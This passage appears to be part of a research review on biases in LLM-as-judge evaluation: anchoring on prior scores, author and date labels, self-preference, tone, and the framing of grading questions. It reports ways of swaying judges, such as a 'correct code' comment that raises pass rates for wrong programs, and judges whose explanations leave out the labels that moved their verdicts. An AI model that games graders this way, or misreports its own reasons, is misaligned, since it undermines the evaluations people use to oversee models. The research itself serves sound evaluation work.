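| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.15) | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.001) | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.001) | +0.1 |
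| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 (−0.05 to +0.04) | +4.2 |

All these models now have successors. The larger or more capable ones did not reliably shift less. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 shifted most, and within the Llama family the smallest model shifted most and the mid-sized one least. The pass rate depends on how many scores lie near 4, which is why Qwen2.5-7B lost twice as many passes as DeepSeek-R1 after a slightly smaller drop in score. The increases for the two larger Llama models could be due to chance.

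Claude's wide interval reflects how much the effect varied between texts. Each task had only one text, so a hundred repeated calls give a precise average for that text but no information about others. The experiment shows that the verdicts depended on the metadata, but because the texts had no reference scores, it does not show that the lower scores were less accurate.

The effect was weakest on code review, where scores fell by 0.05 points on average, compared with 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summarization and 0.34 for factual questions. Each category had five texts, so the difference may come from the particular texts. It probably isn't because code leaves less room for taste, since factual answers don't leave much either and their scores fell the most.

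Scores near 5 have more room to fall than to rise, which could produce a downward shift by itself. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this with the 60 judge-text pairs that averaged between 3.0 and 4.5 without metadata. Scores still fell for 50 of these pairs, and the average change was −0.23.

### Whether the size of the number matters

If a judge starts from the prior score and adjusts, a prior score of 1 should lower the new score more than a prior score of 3.9 does. The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing that had shown a strong effect. The mean score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision note, and 4.36 with a prior score.

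They also recorded the probability that GPT-4.1 gave to each possible first digit of the score. Without metadata, it gave 93% to "5" and 7% to "4". With a prior score, it gave practically 100% to "4", and this was equally true for prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The presence of the metadata mattered, while the size of the number made almost no difference. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this a "threshold-like" pattern. (The text would still have passed, since a score beginning with 4 meets the pass mark.)

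The third condition also added an attempt number and rearranged the metadata, so the prior score may not have caused the change. "Attempt: 3" alone suggests that two earlier versions were inadequate.

GPT-4.1 behaved differently on another text, a summarization task about relativity, where the size of the prior score did matter. Its mean score fell from 4.25 without metadata to 3.82 with a prior score. Each additional point of prior score raised the verdict by about 0.27 points. A straight-line fit predicts a verdict of about 3.4 for a prior score of 1.0 and about 4.2 for a prior score of 3.9, which is close to the verdict without metadata. The attempt number stayed the same throughout this test, so the prior score itself must have caused the differences. Neither a warning to ignore the metadata nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the overall shift.

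Even GPT-4.1, therefore, doesn't show the threshold pattern consistently. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of it on the creative-writing text, with a drop of 0.12 points. The scores from the two larger Llama models barely changed, so they can't distinguish a threshold from no effect.

### Inherited labels on 441 compliance messages

Infobip also had real data, 441 messages from marketing or other messaging campaigns. A classifier built on Llama-3-8B had labeled each message compliant, drifting or prohibited. Compared with human labels, it was right about 219 messages and wrong about 222. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the messages with and without an earlier label. That label was always wrong. It was the classifier's own mistake for the 222 errors, and one of the two wrong labels, chosen at random, for the other 219.

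| GPT-4.1's second judgment | No earlier label | Wrong earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's errors corrected (of 222) | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| Classifier's errors repeated (of 222) | 65.8% | 81.5% |
| Correct on the remaining messages (of 219) | 76.3% | 68.5% |

The wrong label roughly halved the rate of correction. A revision note without a label left the correction rate almost unchanged, at 23.0%. On the remaining messages, GPT-4.1 gave 167 correct verdicts without a label, and 17 of these changed to the assigned wrong label when the prompt included it. These harmful flips resemble the cases in which pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing a colleague's wrong one.

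GPT-4.1 repeated two-thirds of the classifier's errors even without the label. Hiding an earlier verdict stops one judge from copying another, but it doesn't make their mistakes independent if the same messages are hard for both.

The results also don't show whether passing labels along is harmful overall. Without labels, GPT-4.1 judged 215 of the 441 messages correctly, almost the same as the classifier's 219, and a label from an equally accurate source deserves some weight. Every label in this experiment was wrong, but about half of the classifier's real labels were right, and those might have led GPT-4.1 to correct some of its own mistakes.

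### High anchors

The random prior scores were all below the pass mark, so the experiment could not show whether a high prior score makes a judge too lenient. In a safety evaluation, being too lenient would usually be more dangerous than being too strict.

In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) asked six models to find language errors in 123 short passages, each containing three to seven errors. One prompt overstated the number of errors by two and another understated it by two, so the stated numbers differed by four. Between these two prompts, the counts reported by GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed by 3.3 to 3.7. The counts from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed by only 0.1 to 0.2, but both models reported too few errors whatever the prompt said, so this isn't clear evidence that they resisted the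 stated number.

Some models invented errors to reach the stated number. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one of them when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it reported the same error and added five false ones, four of them nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks.

An overstated number of errors in the prompt sometimes lowered the reported count. GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 errors too many on average when given no number, but exactly 2 too many when given the overstated one. When the prompt gave the true number, its score for agreement on the count rose from 0.58 to 0.99. A benchmark that checked only the count would therefore have rated it nearly perfect, even though its score for finding the right errors stayed near 0.20.

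Yang acknowledges that the models may simply have been following instructions. The prompt stated that the text had "exactly" that many errors and told the model to find them, which is a much stronger push than an old score in a metadata field.

The pull was weaker in an experiment on academic reviewing. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) asked language models to score 98 health-research papers from 1 to 4. Each prompt included a score attributed to a specialized model, and every paper was tested with all four possible scores. A reviewer that ignored the supplied score would therefore match it 25% of the time. In the main test, Llama-3.1-8B matched it 32% of the time, and higher supplied scores tended to produce higher final scores (correlation 0.32). But the prompt told the model to treat the supplied score as a Bayesian prior and depart from it only on substantial evidence,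 so again some of the effect comes from following instructions.

A correct anchor can also improve accuracy. When Preiss and Yang supplied the human reviewers' score, Llama-3.1-405B's agreement with that score rose from 64% to 84%. Llama-3.1-8B's agreement rose only from 49% to 55%, and the effect was noisy. Without the anchor, the smaller model matched the human score in 144 reviews, but in 51 of these it stopped matching when the prompt contained that score.

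When a supplied score raised one of Llama-3.1-8B's low scores, the written review also typically contained a larger share of praise and less criticism. A developer therefore can't take a plausible explanation as evidence that the judge reached its score independently.

### Scored examples and earlier grading

Many judge prompts include a sample answer with its mark to show the judge what good work looks like. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) report that adding one 4-point sample answer to the prompt of a judge for a financial assistant changed the judge's scores for unrelated answers. This led them to test five judges (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B) with sample answers worth between 1 and 5 points.

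DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 models tended to give scores close to the sample's mark when that mark was between 1 and 4. A sample with the full 5 points did not pull scores toward 5 in the same way. It changed 35–49% of scores compared with a prompt that had no sample, generally bringing them closer to human ratings.

The sample answer changed along with its mark, which weakens this as evidence of anchoring. A perfect answer shows the judge what the question requires, and a 2-point answer shows what 2 points means. Attaching different marks to the same answer would separate the effect of the mark from the effect of the answer itself.

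Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, used scored examples to try to make the judge's scoring more consistent. GPT-5.4 scored four responses to each of 1,753 questions and was counted as correct if it gave the best response the highest score. Its accuracy was 71.7% without an example, 72.4% when it was shown a good answer to another question with its score, and 73.8% when it was shown a bad answer with its score. The gain from the good answer is well within the margin of error. When the researchers averaged eight scores for each response, the examples made no appreciable difference.

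However, their measure could miss a large anchoring effect. If an example lowered all four scores by a point, the ranking and the accuracy would stay the same. A shared anchor matters much less when choosing the best of several responses than when deciding whether one response passes a fixed mark.

Earlier scores can also reach a judge by accident, when a user grades several submissions in one conversation. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), which covers reports written for advanced software engineering courses, identifies this history as a critical influence on how reliable the grades are. It recommends grading each submission in a separate session.

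### A reported majority

A claim about what most people think is another kind of earlier verdict. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested the effect of adding a false statement that the majority favored the wrong answer. On one dataset of human preferences, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76% to 65%, and Llama 3.3's fell from 75% to 19%.

Newer judges appear to resist this cue. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports no bias toward a stated majority in any of the 2026 language-model judges it covers, although it does find the bias in five typed decision models, an alternative kind of judge. This resistance may not extend to scores, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also 2026 models, both followed the stated error counts closely.

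### Where anchoring arises inside a model

Research on the internal mechanism has used estimation questions rather than grading. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked models questions such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. They measured the pull of the anchors as

A = |median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor| / (high anchor − low anchor)

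An A of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers counted a question as anchored if A exceeded 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. They used a separate test for questions preceded by an irrelevant number, such as the result of a slot machine. Across both types of question, the share anchored ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode to about 61% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B.

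Huang and colleagues then used activation patching to look for the effect inside Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the model's internal activations on a normal prompt, then ran the model on a corrupted prompt while restoring the original activations for one token at one layer at a time. If this brings back the original answer, that token's activations at that layer matter to the answer. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the layers before the middle of the network. From these tests, which covered ten questions and one model, the researchers concluded that anchoring is a shallow association, formed before the model has worked out much of the text's meaning.

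Later work suggests that the location varies. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, studied versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 multiple-choice estimation questions. They measured how strongly each model preferred the correct option to the anchor:

m = logit(correct option) − logit(anchor option)

A logit is the raw score the model gives an option before converting scores to probabilities, so a lower m means the anchor has become more competitive. The researchers then estimated how much each internal component, and each connection between components, contributed to the change in m. Connections accounted for the effect better than individual components did. The important connections were mostly in Llama's earlier layers, which fits the earlier finding, but in Qwen's middle and later layers.

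About two-thirds of the most important connections were the same for high and low anchors, and a set of connections identified with low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. This gives some reason to expect that a high prior score could raise a judge's verdict by the same mechanism through which a low one lowers it.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to grading. Both groups studied Llama-3.1-8B, which showed clear anchoring on estimation questions but no detectable shift as a judge in the prior-score experiment. Grading experiments could adopt a control from Owusu and colleagues, who replaced the anchor with a string of Xs of the same length in tokens and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Comparing "Prior score: 2.0" with the same line after replacing the number with Xs would separate the effect of the number from the effect of learning that somebody had already graded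 the work.

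## Experiments that change the label or the wording of a submission

An earlier score records how somebody graded the work. Other cues are labels that describe the work's origin, such as its author or date, or features of the text itself, such as a confident tone. Labels are easier to study than tone because the experimenter can change one line of the prompt without changing the submission.

### Labels for author, date and education

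*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash as judges on 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The judges had to pick the better text in each pair and give a short reason. The researchers added an invented line about each text, such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field", then reran each pair with the labels swapped. The verdict shift is the difference between the two runs in how often the judge picked the first text.

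GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer in 62 of 100 pairs when that answer had the expert label and the other came from "an unknown source". With the labels swapped, it picked the first answer in 44, a shift of 18 percentage points. The shift was 7 points for the human label over unknown, 4 for human over language model, and 4 for language model over unknown. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rank experts above other humans, humans above language models, and language models above unknown sources. The ranking of experts above other humans is the least certain, because the researchers tested the expert label only with GPT-4o on ELI5 and compared it with "unknown", not directly with "human".

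Date labels had a larger effect. GPT-4o shifted toward answers labeled 2025 over those labeled 1950 by 30 points on ELI5 and 16 points on stories. Gemini-2.5-Flash shifted in the same direction by 16 points on ELI5 and 4 points on stories.

A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), covered six judges and added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. The table shows the shifts on stories, in percentage points toward the first label named.

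| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama3-70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

With only 100 pairs, a shift of a few points could easily be chance. Swapping the gender labels never moved a judge by more than 6 points, and the direction varied. Ethnicity labels also had small and inconsistent effects. The larger shifts in the table are therefore unlikely to be a response to the mere fact that the prompt changed.

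Dates and credentials can be real evidence. A judge that can't check a medical explanation might reasonably prefer one from 2025 to one from 1950, and GPT-4o's date shift was larger on explanations than on stories. But this can't justify Claude-3-Haiku's 71-point shift on stories, because the judge has the whole text and the date doesn't change its quality. Neither study checked the verdicts against human preferences, so the harmful flips can't be separated from the helpful ones.

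### Explanations that leave out the label

In the 2025 study, none of the judges' explanations mentioned a label. They gave reasons such as clarity and completeness. In the 2026 study, about 10% of the explanations on ELI5 and 2% on stories mentioned the label. Many of the ELI5 mentions came from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B, which referred to the author's education in 58% and 76% of their explanations. On stories, Qwen3-235B mentioned education in only 13% of its explanations, even though swapping the education labels moved its verdicts by 74 points.

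Mentioning a label in an explanation doesn't reliably show that the label influenced the verdict either. On ELI5, 25% of Gemma-3-27B's explanations and 46% of Qwen3-235B's mentioned the author's ethnicity, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted the models' verdicts by only 0 and 3 points, respectively.

The experiment's format may have made the omissions more likely. The judges had to output their choice before their reason, so the explanation couldn't have affected the choice. The ELI5 prompt also told them to consider correctness and clarity, which are the kinds of reasons they then gave. A judge that reasons before it chooses might mention the label more often.

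Still, these explanations of what had influenced the verdict were no more reliable than those of the pathologists who said that colleagues' diagnoses didn't influence them. Swapping the label and comparing the verdicts is a more direct way to check whether the label had an effect.

### Labels that identify the judge's own work

A judge may give its own work a high score because the work is good, or because the judge recognizes the style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of style by asking models to choose instead of write. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made story ingredients, such as a one-sentence description of a character. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality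 and coherence.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Most of this difference seems to reflect quality. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the rest, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The overall preference for their own work disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores.

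The researchers next paired each of a judge's own selections with one from another model that the judge had scored about equally. They showed the judge each selection separately, labeled either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of the labels were false. A selection scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, regardless of which model had made it.

All ten judges shifted in this direction, but in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 gave selections labeled as its own higher scores than it gave them without labels, and barely changed its scores for the others. GPT-5.5 barely changed its scores for selections labeled as its own and lowered the others by 0.34 points. Six judges raised the scores of selections labeled as their own and also lowered the others. A list of story ingredients has no correct score, so the experiment shows that the scores depended on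 the label but cannot show which scores were wrong.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, after having another model rewrite them all in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a 10-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Because the feasibility score fell, general leniency toward the judges' own work can't fully explain the label's effect.

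Real model names have a different effect because they also carry a reputation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 write a blog post for each of ten titles and then choose the best post for each title. They repeated the vote with no names, with true names and with two sets of false names.

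- Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time without names, 11% when they were correctly labeled Gemini, and 51% when they were labeled Claude.
- Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time without names, 60% when they were correctly labeled Claude, and 18% when they were labeled Gemini.

Scores for coherence, informativeness and conciseness moved much less, by at most 12 percentage points. The votes come from only ten titles, and the names on all three posts changed together, so a post may have gained partly because a competitor got a worse name. Gemini's low votes for posts labeled "Gemini" contrast with the later experiment by Chae and colleagues, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the scores of work described as "your own". The model versions and tasks differ, and a judge could also plausibly favor its own work while rating its own brand name poorly.

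Hiding the models' names may remove only part of the bias. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Visa Research, five models explained the payment risks of different kinds of merchant, then scored their own and one another's explanations out of 10. Gemini-2.5 Pro scored itself 0.77 points above the average it received from the other four models, and Grok 4 scored itself 0.71 above, while GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored themselves about 0.3 below. When the researchers replaced the names with "Expert 1" to "Expert 5", these gaps shrank by about a quarter but kept their direction.

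The gaps reflect general leniency as well as self-preference, because a judge that scores everyone generously will also score itself above the average it gets from others. Twenty-six payment specialists scored the same explanations 0.46 points lower on average than the models did, so the models that seemed self-critical may have been closer to the human standard.

### Nationality and political topics

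In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) ran a much larger experiment on attribution. Four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated how much it agreed with every statement, once with no source and once with each of nine attributions, such as "a person", "a person from China" or a named language model. This produced 192,000 ratings.

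When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and author. All four judges gave lower ratings when the statements were attributed to a person from China. Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model, showed the largest drop, at 6 percentage points. On international relations, agreement fell by 24 points for Deepseek Reasoner, 14 for Grok 2, a statistically uncertain 5 for Mistral, and 3 for o3-mini. The attribution had no visible effect on environmental topics. Changing the supposed author from a person to a language model made less than a point of difference.

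The judges' explanations often mentioned the label. For example, Deepseek Reasoner gave 85% agreement to a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty when the author was labeled "a person", and 0% when the author was labeled "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a case for universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was labeled American, with the explanation that the proposal did not match the American system.

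Germani and Spitale suggest that the models were judging whether a statement fitted its supposed author rather than whether it was right. That would be a misreading of the task more than a dislike of Chinese people, and it would explain why the effect was concentrated on topics where governments have well-known positions. But the ratings measured agreement, and a model asked to judge the quality of an argument might react differently.

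*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) also reports that the answering model's name matters little on factual questions and more on political ones. Seven judges, including Llama 3.3 70B, GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored three models' answers to 58 questions, with and without the name. One of the 18 pairings of judge and answering model that the paper lists for factual questions showed a difference at the usual 5% significance level, which is what chance alone would produce. Two of the 18 pairings for political and preference questions showed such a difference.

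That contrast is too small to show much. Some differences were larger within narrower groups of questions, but one of the clearest, in Llama 3.3 70B's scores for GPT OSS 120B on political topics, is based on nine answers. The direction of the effect is also unclear, because the paper's formula subtracts the score with the name from the score without it. A positive result should therefore mean that the name lowered the score, but the text describes positive results as increases.

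The evidence for a stronger effect on political topics therefore comes mainly from Germani and Spitale. But labels can also affect factual grading. In the 2026 study by Marioriyad and colleagues, the average shift across all labels was 18 points on ELI5's factual explanations, not far below the 23 points on stories.

### Why wording is harder to study than a label

Rewording a submission can also change its quality. Making an essay sound more confident, for example, may turn a defensible claim into an overstatement, and a lower score would then be fair.

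Tone can also be legitimate evidence. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it answers flatly and 50% of the time when it expresses doubt. A judge that can't check the answers should trust the doubtful ones less. If the rubric covers honesty, the judge also has to grade the doubt itself. "I'm not sure, but I think the capital of Australia is Sydney" is as wrong as the flat statement, but the reader is warned that it may be wrong. A judge should fail both answers on correctness but prefer the doubtful one on calibration, meaning how well stated confidence matches accuracy.

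Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by using submissions whose correctness doesn't depend on the wording. Changing a program's comments doesn't affect how it runs, and adding "I think" to a trivia answer doesn't affect whether it names the right person. Researchers can also compare the model's grades with those of human graders, who should mark a submission down too if a rewrite has made it worse. Chae and colleagues removed differences in wording altogether by using a list of ready-made story ingredients.

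### Expressions of doubt

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports tests on 2,000 answers to general-knowledge questions. The researchers had GPT-4o add a phrase of doubt or certainty to each answer, and people then checked the results. The judges received a reference answer and only had to decide whether the submission was correct, so they did not need its tone as evidence. The table covers 1,000 answers originally written by GPT-4, of which 844 were correct.

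| Judge | Correct answers accepted: plain → with doubt | Wrong answers accepted: plain → with doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 53.2% → 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 32.1% → 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 14.7% → 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 8.3% → 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 17.9% → 11.4% |

Phrases expressing doubt made four of the five judges stricter. GPT-4o's rejection rate for correct answers rose from about 7% to 26%. Phrases expressing certainty had much smaller effects and, if anything, slightly lowered acceptance. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures may not hold for newer models.

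Some of the added phrases may have sounded like refusals. One answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names an actor, which a strict judge might count as declining to answer. The phrasing made little difference to human graders. Three groups of three people graded answers to the same 100 questions, with each group seeing one version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on the plain and confident versions and 87.0% on the doubtful one.

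GPT-4o was less affected when it had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. Its accuracy fell from 93.3% when both were plain to 88.3% when only the correct one expressed doubt. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

The researchers also tested whether expressing doubt could reverse the ranking of two models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons when neither expressed doubt, but only 22.8% when the researchers added doubt to its answers alone. A developer who trains a model to admit uncertainty could therefore see its benchmark score fall even though its answers are just as accurate. If the same judge supplied the reward in training, the model could learn to stop admitting uncertainty.

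### Programs that describe themselves as correct

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested judges on programs that people had submitted to coding contests. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs and removed all the comments. They made changes that did not affect what the programs did. The simplest was to add the comment "correct code" at the top. Without running the programs, the judges had to determine whether each one solved its task. The table gives the results for Python.

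| Judge | Correct programs passed: plain → with comment | Wrong programs passed: plain → with comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 36.9% → 49.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 79.7% → 88.1% | 36.5% → 48.2% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 64.2% → 82.8% | 19.3% → 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.0% → 83.3% | 16.5% → 41.9% |

The comment made every judge pass more programs, both correct and incorrect. Half of the programs were correct, so the effect on overall accuracy was mixed. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 71.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B's rose from about 66% to 71% because it had been failing half of the correct programs. A developer who looked only at accuracy could conclude that the comment had helped Llama-3.1-70B, although the model now passed more than twice as many wrong programs. If most submissions were wrong, as they might be on a hard task, the comment would reduce Llama-3.1-70B's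 accuracy.

A comment that misdescribed the program's task had the opposite effect, often a stronger one. GPT-4o passed 86.5% of the correct Java programs without the comment and 59.8% with it. A misleading comment is a fault in a program, but it doesn't stop the program from working, and the judges were supposed to assess only whether the program worked.

Comments about the program's author mattered less. A comment implying that an expert had written the program usually moved the pass rate by only a few points. A comment implying that the author was a beginner lowered it more consistently. For example, the share of correct JavaScript programs that Claude-3.5-Sonnet passed fell from 67% to 48%. GPT-4o, by contrast, responded strongly to the expert label on ELI5. This may be because the ELI5 label appeared to come from whoever ran the evaluation, whereas a comment inside a program is the author's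 own claim, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

Some other results are hard to explain as a reasonable use of evidence. Replacing meaningful variable names with 24 random letters makes a program harder for people to read, but it usually made the judges more likely to pass it. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect. When eight were added, the share of correct Python programs that Gemini-2.0-Flash passed rose from 80% to 89%, and the share of wrong ones rose from 37% to 53%. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that the added length may be responsible, since judges often favor longer submissions.

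The researchers also asked Gemini-2.0-Flash to write test cases before it gave a verdict, though it couldn't run them. This reduced the effect of misleading descriptions by about two-thirds. The words "Correct code" still raised the pass rate by 8 points for correct programs and 7 for wrong ones. The judge's accuracy on the plain programs fell from 72% to 67%.

*Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes a related design in which a judge compares two programs. One program is given a confident but flawed justification, or a long note in its favor, while its code stays the same. Such a note is more like a coding agent's closing summary than a two-word comment is. However, a flawed justification may deserve a lower score if the developer wants the judge to grade the explanation as well as the code.

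None of these comments were tailored to a particular judge. *Can You Trick the Grader?* examines deliberate attempts to sway judges and reports that persuasive language inflated the scores of incorrect math solutions by up to 8% on average.

### Claims the judge already believes

Whether a judge agrees with a submission can also affect the score it gives. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang et al., 2026) asked 15 models to rate the persuasiveness of short arguments from 1 to 7. In the paper's main example, "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" scored 6. Human raters gave both a 1, because neither sentence offers an argument.

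Every model rated the negated versions of harmful claims above the originals. The average gap under one prompt was 2.5 points for DeepSeek v3.2, 1.6 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.8 for Qwen3-4B. Telling the models to judge the rhetoric regardless of whether they agreed did not eliminate the gap. Zahraei and colleagues also examined explanations for bare claims that had received at least 5 points. In 88% of these, the model noted the lack of evidence but gave a high score anyway, typically because the claim was true. Unlike most of the explanations in the label experiments, these gave a plausible reason for the score, but the judge had been told to ignore that reason.

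This experiment changes a submission's conclusion while keeping its form fixed, so it isn't a pure test of wording. True claims may also be more persuasive to an informed reader. To separate belief from real-world truth, the researchers trained OLMo-3 7B on about 1,000 documents praising an invented person, Soriel Anvik. The model's score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6. After separate training on 836 critical documents, its score for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7. The average changes were much smaller, between 1 and 2 points.

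The training experiment shows that giving a model a belief can change its scores, even when there is no fact for the belief to match. It doesn't show that the model stopped taking truth into account. A model trained on a thousand documents praising Anvik may treat his intelligence as an established fact and rate the claim accordingly, as it does with the claim about bleach.

The same problem occurred with longer submissions. When Zahraei and colleagues gave judges well-written essays that differed in their conclusions, GPT-4o-mini scored those with harmful conclusions 2.8 points lower and Gemma-2-9b scored them 3.4 points lower, while Llama-3.1-8B's scores differed by only 0.2. A developer can't hide an essay's conclusion from the judge the way they can hide an author's name, because the conclusion is part of what the judge has to grade.

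## Experiments that change the grading question or its stated consequences

Even a judge that sees no earlier score or label is given a grading question, and some judges are also told what the evaluation is for. Researchers have varied the question's wording and the stated purpose while keeping the submissions the same.

### Asking whether a text is toxic or non-toxic

Hwang and colleagues gave 14 judges 3,300 items to check: 1,000 answers for truthfulness, 300 responses for successful jailbreaks, 1,000 texts for toxicity and 1,000 sentences for grammar. Each judge answered a positive and a negative question about every item, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. For each question, the judge wrote a one-sentence rationale and then answered "yes" or "no".

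A consistent judge says "yes" to exactly one of the two questions. The inconsistency rate is the share of items on which it doesn't:

inconsistency = P(yes to both) + P(no to both)

The agreement tendency is the share of "yes" answers across both questions, minus one half. It comes to

agreement tendency = ½ × [P(yes to both) − P(no to both)]

so a judge that never contradicts itself scores zero. The table shows seven of the judges, all of which now have successors.

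| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average inconsistency | Agreement tendency (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.4% | −3.5 |
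| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% | +0.2 |

The three smallest judges, including Qwen 2.5 1.5B at 47.7%, all contradicted themselves on more than 45% of items. Random guessing would produce contradictions on 50%. The researchers also ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts to check for ordinary randomness. Only 0.8% of its verdicts disagreed, so most of its 5.7% contradiction rate comes from the wording. They did not repeat this check on the other judges.

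All four Llama models leaned toward "yes" and all four OpenAI models toward "no". The leanings look small because they are averaged over every item, and the larger judges answered most items consistently. Combining the two measures shows that about four-fifths of GPT-5's contradictions were double "no" answers, while about four-fifths of Llama 3.3 70B's were double "yes" answers. Whether a leaning makes a judge lenient or severe depends on how the question is worded. A judge inclined to say "yes" will fail more texts if asked whether they are toxic, and pass more if asked whether they are non-toxic.

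One of GPT-5's contradictions involved a request to design a video game glorifying violence against civilians. The positive question was whether the response provided "actionable, concrete guidance" toward the prohibited goal. GPT-5 answered yes, because the response listed specific design elements such as missions, weapons and a morally ambiguous hero. The negative question was whether the response avoided giving such guidance. GPT-5 also answered yes, because the description was generic and had no steps for building the game. The same response would therefore be recorded as a successful jailbreak in an evaluation using the first question and as safe in one using the second.

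### Framing or trouble with negation

A judge could also contradict itself because it mishandles the word "not". If it ignored the word completely, it would give the same answer to both questions. With equal numbers of true and false answers to grade, it would answer "yes" to both questions about as often as "no" to both, and its agreement tendency would be near zero.

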